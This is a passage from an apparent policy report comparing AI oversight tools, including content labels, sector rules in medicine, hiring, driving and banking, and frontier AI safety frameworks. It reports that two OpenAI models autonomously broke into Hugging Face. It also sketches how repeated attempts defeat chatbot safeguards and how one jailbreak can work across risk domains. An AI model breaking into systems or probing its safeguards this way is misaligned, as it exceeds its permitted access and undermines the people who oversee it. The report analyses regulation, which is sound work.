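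A ban on a result is a performance-based rule, but persuasion researchers cannot yet agree on which result to measure. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to the planning duties that suit such a domain. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce their risks to elections and public debate, and to submit to audits. But the European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for a misleading verification badge, a poor archive of advertisements and researchers' lack of access to data, which are all easier to check than how well a platform manages those risks.

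### Labels in Europe and China

The AI Act's transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, though existing generators got extra time to add technical marks. Developers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a form that software can read. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, meaning realistic synthetic images, sound or video of real people, places or events, must disclose that it is artificial. For obviously artistic or satirical work, a discreet notice is enough. AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a notice, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

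China's AI-labeling rules, in force since September 2025, put more work on platforms. AI services must add a visible or audible label and hide another in the file's metadata. A platform must check for the hidden label before it distributes the file. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader says they used AI, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If only the platform's own software detects signs of AI, the platform describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Users may not remove labels. A service can supply a file without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

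Most experiments on labels measure belief or persuasion immediately after people see the content, and the results are discouraging. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the arguments did not significantly change their persuasive effect, although nearly everyone believed the label.

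In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines as false. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime still influenced people who had been warned that it was fake, even when they believed the warning.

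These findings make sense, because a label describes where a message came from, while the message persuades through its content, and a good argument for a tax is just as good if a machine wrote it. The case for labels is stronger when the deception is about the origin, as in a fake video of a candidate or a call that imitates a relative's voice. Labels also help investigators trace a campaign if the people behind it used a compliant tool and left the mark in place.

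### Political advertisements, deepfakes and the courts

Since October 2025 another EU law has required political advertisements to show who paid for them, how much, which election they concern and whether they were targeted at particular groups. It also restricts the use of personal data for targeting. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, so voters there see fewer paid political messages on the largest platforms, though lawmakers had wanted better-labelled advertising. The law doesn't cover unpaid accounts run by chatbots, which may become more attractive to campaigns that can no longer buy advertisements.

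American states have concentrated on deepfakes of candidates, and California's experience shows the legal limits. One 2024 law prohibited materially deceptive election content, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video using an imitation of her voice, challenged both. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the first law, pointing out that the label it required would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 the judge struck down both laws, the first because it violated the First Amendment and the second because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

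These rulings did not depend on whether deepfakes persuade people. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court had already refused to exclude false statements as a category from constitutional protection, partly because other people can rebut them.

Officials have had more success with rules that regulate the channel carrying the message. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that an existing law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. It then fined the consultant responsible $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, paid $1 million and agreed to stricter customer checks, much like those the new DNA policy requires of suppliers.

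### Who has to act

| Instrument | Who has to act | How people can avoid it | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Supplier or maker of benchtop machines | Unscreened suppliers, short pieces, old machines | Estimated coverage and mock orders, none on attacks |
| Coordinated disclosure and reporting | Researcher and software maker | Keeping the flaw secret | Disclosure speeds up fixes; too early for the EU duty |
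| Staged access | AI developer | An equally capable open model | Head start of months, effect on attacks unknown |
| Removing training data | AI developer | Further training or information in the prompt | Small in cyber, larger in biology |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | AI developer and user | Harm too small or spread out to prove | None known |
| Labels | AI developer, publisher and platform | Unlabelled tools, removing the mark | Little or none on persuasion by argument |
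| Political advertising rules | Advertiser and platform | Unpaid posts | Google and Meta withdrew |

These rules and safeguards differ most in whether a third party can stop the harm. A DNA supplier can refuse an order and a telephone company can block a call, but when a message is only labeled, the person it is meant to influence has to decide how to respond.

Some instruments work in more than one domain when such an intermediary exists. Customer checks suit telephone companies as well as DNA suppliers, and researchers have used coordinated disclosure to repair DNA screening software. Marking AI output may be more useful in biology than in persuasion, where a voter who sees an "AI-generated" label learns only that AI wrote the argument. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their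 function. A DNA supplier's software could read the watermark and act on it, for example by relying on checks that the design tool had already made.

This counts against assigning each oversight tool to a whole domain. Lawmakers could still match tools to harms more narrowly, by finding whoever can interrupt a particular harm and choosing a duty that person or company can carry out. They would then have to keep checking that the intermediary can still interrupt the harm, because a laboratory that prints its own DNA no longer needs the supplier, and someone who runs a downloaded model no longer needs the developer's permission.

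## Case studies: what AI rules in medicine, hiring, driving and banking achieved

Most rules on AI-assisted misuse are too new to evaluate. Regulators of medical devices, hiring, cars and banks have spent longer dealing with software that learns from data, and they chose different tools: advance approval of updates, published audits, crash reports and internal checks. Their experience shows how these tools perform when a technology changes quickly or firms use it in different ways.

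### Medicine: approving a range of updates in advance

A company that changes an authorised medical device in the United States normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule is reasonable for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but awkward for software that its maker could improve every few months by training it on new scans. Since a review can take months, the maker may leave a known weakness in place to avoid another application.

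A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises them, can make them later without a new application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans in December 2022. The agency's draft guidance covered only machine learning, but *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the final version applies to AI more broadly. The FDA issued the current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

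An invented example shows where the limits of a plan lie. Suppose the FDA has authorised a program that looks for bleeding in adults' brain scans and alerts a radiologist. The plan lets the maker retrain the program on new scans, provided that false alarms stay below a set level and that the new version reliably catches at least 90% of bleeds. "Reliably" means that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 90%. The maker tests a retrained version on 400 scans with known bleeds, and it catches 376 of them, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is roughly

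$$0.94 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{400}} = 0.917$$

If false alarms are also low enough, the maker can release the update without asking the FDA again. With only 100 test scans, the same 94% would give a lower end of 0.893, and the maker would have to keep the old version or collect more scans.

The plan does not cover changes to who the device is for or what it does. If the maker wants the program to read children's scans, or to look for blood clots as well, the maker needs a new application, however well the program performs.

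The plan combines a performance-based rule with a management-based one, because the FDA approves both the result and the procedure for reaching it. The revision lag almost disappears for routine updates. But the FDA has to decide at the start whether a test will be good enough for versions nobody has built yet. It can insist on a good test only because it can keep the product off the market.

Uptake is hard to measure because the FDA doesn't seem to publish a running total of authorised plans. An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised with a plan in February 2020. The software helps people with little training take ultrasound images of the heart. The agency's public list passed 1,200 AI-enabled devices in 2025. Roughly half of those reached the market before Congress acted, and plans still seem to be the exception among newer devices.

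There is also no good evidence yet on whether patients benefit. A fair comparison would be difficult, since companies confident in their testing are probably more likely to propose a plan. Recalls give some reason for caution. Lee and colleagues reported in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Those figures concern AI devices in general, but if reviewers and manufacturers miss faults in a finished product, tests written years in advance can miss them too.

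### Hiring: an audit law with few audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that scores or selects job candidates, and took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

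If 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this is a rule of thumb. The city set no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They covered 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

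An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may not use such software, and nobody can tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

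Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. In interviews for Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail that threshold. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

The number of audits grew only slightly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall outside the law.

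In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

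The department relies mainly on complaints, so misdirected calls left it with little to investigate. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why it receives so few complaints or to start looking for violations itself. In January 2026, the city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* ordered a study of how such tools affect municipal employees, but did not limit private employers' freedom to exempt themselves.

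### Bad drafting or the wrong instrument?

Supporters of bias audits could reasonably say that New York never tested them properly, and that the council could fix several faults while keeping the audits. It could require every employer that uses hiring software to register it, including those that claim an exemption, so that the city could tell whether an employer with no audit had claimed an exemption or failed to comply. The city could keep all the audits in one place. The council could also give duties to the companies that build the tools, because they hold the data auditors need, although a city has limited power over firms based elsewhere.

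Another drafting fault is that New York gives honest employers no protection if publishing a poor ratio helps someone sue them under federal discrimination law. The maximum penalty for not publishing is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and enforcement has been rare. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that a firm in this position will avoid a study that may reveal an expensive problem or, in this case, bury it.

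Even a well-drafted version would have depended on job seekers to put pressure on employers, and people who need work can seldom refuse to apply because of a poor impact ratio. Wright and colleagues found that none of the reports explained enough to guide that choice. Candidates also can't compare the software with human recruiters, because no law makes employers publish those recruiters' biases.

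Missing data also makes the impact ratio less reliable. Suppose in the earlier example another 400 applicants left their sex blank, and 60 of them advanced. If all 400 were women, the women's selection rate would be 310 / 1,400, or 22%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often push a tool below 0.8. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city leaves auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

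Drafting and enforcement therefore probably explain why there are so few audits, while the choice of instrument explains why more audits would have helped applicants only a little. The pace of AI development had little to do with either problem, since the law's definition of a tool was broad enough to include newer kinds of AI. The variety of uses mattered more, because the awkward test of how heavily an employer relies on the software was written to cover the many ways employers use it.

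### Driving: crash reports as an early warning

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) started with a more modest demand. In 2021 it ordered named companies to report certain crashes that happen while automation is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving under certain conditions, from Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. The current version, in force since June 2025, treats them as follows:

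| Type of crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployed, or pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage, with exceptions for some minor crashes | Report the following month | No report |

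NHTSA issued the order under its existing power to demand information about possible defects, so it did not have to wait for a new law or decide how safe a driverless car should be. It amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025, which is quick by the standards of car regulation. The order has stayed in force as the technology has gone from test vehicles to a commercial taxi service.

Before 2021, NHTSA had limited timely information about these crashes, and what it had varied from company to company. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it now expects about 9,100 initial reports a year, and reports have contributed to numerous investigations. NHTSA also found that reports of minor collisions were rarely useful, so in 2025 it stopped requiring many of them.

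In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes, including some in which cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The order is meant to prompt this kind of action, and it is a likely source of the evidence because companies have to report such crashes, though NHTSA also uses complaints and news reports.

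Self-reporting requires some way to catch companies that leave things out. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Investigators could establish the facts because there was a victim, a video and a known operator.

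### What crash reports leave out

The figures cannot show which company's cars are safest, because NHTSA does not collect mileage with the reports. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 15 in 2 million. The first has more crashes, but only 3 per million miles, compared with 7.5 for the second. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it was not designed for such comparisons.

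The companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. An operator of driverless taxis usually learns of a crash at once from the car's sensors, while the maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may learn of it only if the owner complains. A company with better data can therefore look more dangerous than one that knows little about its cars. AI developers would have the same problem, because a firm that monitors its users closely would report more misuse than one that does not.

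NHTSA estimates that the 2025 amendment reduced the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. The amendment also ended the reporting of Level 2 crashes in which the car had to be towed but none of the more serious criteria applied. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports criticised that change and urged the government to strengthen the programme instead. Such changes also make trends harder to interpret, since a fall in reports after June 2025 might reflect safer cars or just the narrower definition. NHTSA cited comparability with older data as a reason to keep the 30-second threshold.

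The largest gap in crash reporting is dangerous driving that has not yet caused a crash. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo reported no collisions, so crash reports would not have revealed the problem, but local records did. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, after installing a fix that it said was fully in place by 17 November. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) also covers the continuing reports.) NHTSA has declined to require companies to report near misses because of the extra burden.

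NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It also wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and write tests for them, so that manufacturers can know for certain whether their cars comply. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the same standard for braking.

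This history fits the idea that the right regulatory tool depends on how mature a field is. NHTSA gathered information while nobody knew how driverless cars would fail, and is turning to performance-based rules now that the failures are more familiar.

### Banking: fifteen years of checking models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate how much they might lose in a bad month and flag payments that look like fraud. In 2011 two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance told banks to keep an inventory of their models, document how each one works, have it tested by people who did not build it, and monitor it in use. It was not formally binding, but examiners could criticise a bank that neglected it, so in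 practice it was close to a management-based rule.

This suits an industry in which a large bank may have hundreds of models that do different things. Officials could not write a technical standard for all of them, but they could require each bank to find out whether its own models work.

For instance, suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, which is 200 people, and 290 do. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the number by about

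$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 14$$

The error is more than six times that, so the reviewer would tell the developers to correct the model or limit its use. But many borrowers default at the same time in a recession, so the reviewer would also have to ask whether the error came from a flaw in the model or from an unusually bad year.

The guidance did not prevent JPMorgan from losing more than $6 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives the following year, in 2012. The bank's own review found that its new risk model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The bank had a process for checking models, but it failed, and the reviewers approved this one.

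Outside inspectors have found many such weaknesses. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank examined the models that 65 large banks used to calculate how much capital they needed. It found more than 5,000 shortcomings, and its corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, on which capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion, or 12%. The banks had a financial interest in models that understated risk. The review is the best evidence from the four sectors that outside inspection improves on self-checking alone, although it covered models that supervisors had to approve, which get more scrutiny than most.

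Generative AI is difficult to fit into this system. A bank can check a loan model's predictions against what later happened, but a chatbot's summary of a contract may have no single correct version. The bank also usually buys the underlying model from a developer that does not reveal the training data and may update the model at any time. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of financial firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. Banks can validate a particular use instead of the whole model, for example by testing it on a few hundred typical contracts and having an employee check each summary. Singapore's central bank reviewed banks' practices in 2024 and found that they mostly used generative AI to assist staff, with people checking the results.

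In April 2026, US supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance with a version intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and said that failing to follow it would not in itself lead to criticism. They excluded generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing quickly. Under Coglianese and Lazer's theory, fast change is instead a reason to choose a management-based rule. The supervisors may have feared that a method designed for loan models would produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. Banks' general duties to manage their risks and suppliers still cover generative AI, but examiners have less specific guidance to apply.

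### Does finance have a gap in AI rules?

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, published in September 2026, seems to show that federal policy neglects finance. It combines 684 federal documents on AI with ratings from 272 experts, who judged how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to 24 kinds of AI risk. Finance has the widest mismatch between vulnerability and coverage of any sector. It got the top rating of 5 for 17 of the risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any risk domain mention it. One of the 17 is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance. Of all 684 documents, only 93 mention finance, and 36 of those describe specific measures in any detail.

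The paper measures the mismatch by converting each rating $v$ to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{v - 1}{4} - \text{share of documents}$$

Fraud in finance has a rating of 5 and a share of 20%, so its divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A divergence of zero would require every federal document on fraud to discuss finance, including those written for hospitals or the army. So 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the necessary rules are missing, though the score can rank sectors, as the paper uses it. A failed bill also counts the same as a major executive order, and the count relies on a language model to classify the documents.

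The paper's main caveat is that general laws and sector rules may already cover these risks. The collection of documents leaves out most rules that do not address AI directly, such as the 2011 guidance, which applied to every kind of model, including machine learning, years before most federal documents on AI existed. For banks' ordinary use of predictive models, the caveat is probably right and the gap in coverage much smaller than it looks.

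It is less convincing for generative AI, because the agencies excluded such systems from the guidance that might have filled the gap. It also does little about fraud. Model risk management makes a bank check its own software, but it does not restrain a criminal who uses someone else's software to imitate a customer's voice and empty an account. Banks have other defences against fraud, such as identity checks and limits on transfers.

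### What carries over to deliberate misuse

Most of the harm that these sector rules address is accidental. A faulty program for reading brain scans does not try to deceive the FDA, and patients do not change their symptoms to avoid its tests. If it misses 6% of bleeds, it fails about 6% of the patients who have one. Now suppose that a chatbot's safeguards fail to stop 6% of requests for help with a cyberattack. An attacker who tries 50 times, with independent results, gets through at least once with probability

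$$1 - 0.94^{50} = 0.95$$

An attacker who learns from each refusal would do even better. A pass mark that is adequate for accidents can therefore be useless against misuse, and a test that stays the same for years gives attackers time to find its gaps. Change control plans would have to allow for this, perhaps by requiring new attack tests for every update.

Change control plans also depend on a stated purpose, such as finding bleeds in adults' brains. General-purpose models have no such purpose, so a regulator could not easily say which updates fall outside the plan. It could instead set the limit by ability, for example by letting a developer release updates that stay below an agreed score on cyberattack tests and requiring a new review above it. Change control plans look more promising for defensive software such as DNA screening, where officials could agree in advance on how to test each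 update to the list of dangerous sequences.

The sector regulators know whom to regulate. The FDA receives applications, NHTSA lists the companies subject to its order, and bank supervisors can send in examiners. New York's hiring law shows that being able to identify a firm is not enough if the firm can decide for itself whether it is covered. In biosecurity, cyber and persuasion, whoever causes the harm will rarely be a licensed firm, so these rules can transfer only to the companies whose products or services that person uses, such as AI developers, software makers and DNA suppliers.

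Crash reporting probably transfers best to cyber, which has enough recognisable incidents to learn from. A good version would fill two gaps in NHTSA's reporting by also collecting a measure of use and including serious near misses. For biology, nearly all the information would have to come from near misses. For persuasion, a company could report accounts it has closed for running covert campaigns, but it could rarely report the campaigns' effects.

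Banking rules require someone independent to challenge a model, and the same requirement could apply to AI developers in all three domains. A developer could, for instance, give its biosecurity tests to a team whose pay does not depend on the release date. The bank failures suggest that such a team needs the backing of outside inspectors, who would need to know biology, computer security or psychology, depending on the risk. This supports using different expertise in each domain more than using different tools.

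The four histories are a poor test of the matching claim because the regulators did not choose freely among all the instruments and then compare results. The FDA could already withhold authorisation, NHTSA could demand crash information, and bank examiners were inside the banks, whereas New York City had little power over the companies that write hiring software. These differences in existing powers explain the choice of instrument at least as well as pace or coherence does, and they also explain much of the difference in results. No regulator would have comparable powers over copies of an AI model that people have already downloaded.

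## Comparison of texts: single frameworks that cover several risk domains

Regulators can't treat a general-purpose AI model as one kind of product, as they do brain-scan software or driverless cars, because it has too many uses. Officials in Europe, the United States and China have therefore written frameworks that each address several risks. The largest AI companies have done the same for their own models.

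### The case for one set of rules

A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) gets its skills in biology, hacking and persuasion. Securing the weights well therefore reduces the risk in all three domains, and a developer has to build that security only once. If three agencies each wrote a security standard, the developer would have more paperwork and probably no better security. Safeguards in different domains can also fail together, since a trick that makes a model ignore its rules about malware may work for toxins too.

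Evaluators in all three domains also need a version of the model with few safeguards, computing time, engineers who can fix faulty tests, and several weeks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for such models, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If three agencies tested one after another, a release would wait 12 weeks instead of four.

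A single framework can also add up the risks. Suppose three regulators each accept a 2% chance per year that a model causes a serious incident in their own domain. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

$$1 - 0.98^3 = 0.059$$

or about 6%, and nobody has decided whether that is acceptable. The EU Code avoids this by making companies judge the overall risk as well as each separate one. Separate rules also need borders. An AI-written phishing email is both persuasion and part of a cyberattack, so two agencies might both regulate it, or each might leave it to the other.

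The best argument for uniform rules concerns harms that nobody planned for. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law on criminal misuse of AI would require a criminal user, and this case had none. The EU Code covers such cases under loss of control, one of four risks that companies must always assess. The other three are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also look for risks outside that list, and the Code's examples include public mental health and concentration of power.

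How well this works depends on the companies, because they are the ones who search for the dangers. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning implies that a firm has little reason to search for a danger that would bring it new duties. Broad wording also did not give the EU early warning of the break-in. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office is now looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches them.

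### Four texts compared

California's SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Governor Newsom presented the new law as a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. New York largely followed SB 53, rewriting its RAISE Act to use similar definitions. In China, a national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025.

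| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains covered | Biology, cyber and persuasion | Biology and part of cyber, hardly any persuasion | Much as in California | All three, among many other risks |
| What triggers the duties | Signing the Code and having a model with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Much as in California | Nothing, since it is advice |
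| What differs by domain | Risk scenarios, tests and capability tiers | The definition of harm; companies choose their own tests and thresholds | Much as in California | Suggested safeguards, such as keeping weapons data out of training |
| How it is updated | Companies review their frameworks at least every 12 months; the AI Office can organise a revision of the Code | Companies review their frameworks every year; a state department recommends new definitions to the legislature | Companies review their frameworks every year; a new state office can write rules | The committee issues new versions, so far in 2024 and 2025 |
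| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but regulators can enforce the AI Act duties behind it | In force since January 2026 | Signed, due to apply from January 2027 | Not binding |

SB 53 treats the three domains differently. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For biological weapons, the definition covers a model that gives a person expert-level help. For cyberattacks, it covers only a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs at every step seems to fall outside it. It covers persuasion mainly as theft by false pretences, and again only if the model acts without such oversight. Spreading false stories before an election would not normally count, however many voters were misled. Constitutional protection of speech may be one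 reason for leaving this out.

The thresholds for computing power fit some domains better than others. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's. A biological design tool can therefore be among the most capable of its kind and still fall below both. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10²⁶ for others. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

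Of the frameworks compared here, China's covers the widest range of risks but requires the least. Its main scheme grades risks by where people use a system, how capable the system is and how many people it reaches, rather than by domain. China's binding duties are in separate rules, such as those on labelling AI content.

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

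The two American laws are less secure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override both laws.

### One process, different tests

Under the EU Code, a company takes every serious risk through the same steps. It writes scenarios of how harm might happen, gathers background information, tests the model and estimates how probable and severe the harm is. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps until, as CSET explains, all the risks are acceptable. The company must also monitor the model after release.

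This is a management-based rule, and its content can vary greatly between risks. For example, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk they assess. A company can skip outside evaluation for a single risk if the new model is no more dangerous on that risk than one that has already passed. An update that improved only a model's programming might need new cyber tests but no new biology tests.

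The uniform process causes trouble with persuasion. For each of the four named risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. For other risks, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code does not allow this for harmful manipulation, although researchers have no agreed way to measure it. A company could set a tier at a 15-point shift in opinion after one conversation. That would be easy to test but would reveal little about what most concerns Samwald and colleagues, which is influence that people cannot detect, exerted over many conversations. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* warned that an earlier draft left companies wide discretion over what counts as election manipulation. The final definition still depends on words such as "strategic distortion".

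METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could satisfy the EU Code and SB 53 with one document. In its example of a cyber tier, a model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The developer would then have to protect the model's weights against most thieves and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

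METR last updated the example in November 2025. Within months, the newest models had solved nearly all of the UK AI Security Institute's tasks of eight hours or more. The institute estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows nearly sixfold between annual reviews. The Code partly allows for this by requiring a company to review its framework sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. SB 53 requires a yearly update (ZwillGen, 2025) but doesn't require an earlier one.

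### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these frameworks, companies set capability thresholds and promise safeguards when a model reaches them, but they disagree about which risks to include. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the 2025 versions.

| Framework | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |
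|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Removed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold added |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Threshold | Under investigation | Not included |
| Meta, February 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Not included |

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 as medium risks for persuasion, which still allowed their release. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its usage rules and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations. The framework now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths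 or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe, large-scale harm. A model that reaches the threshold needs further safeguards.

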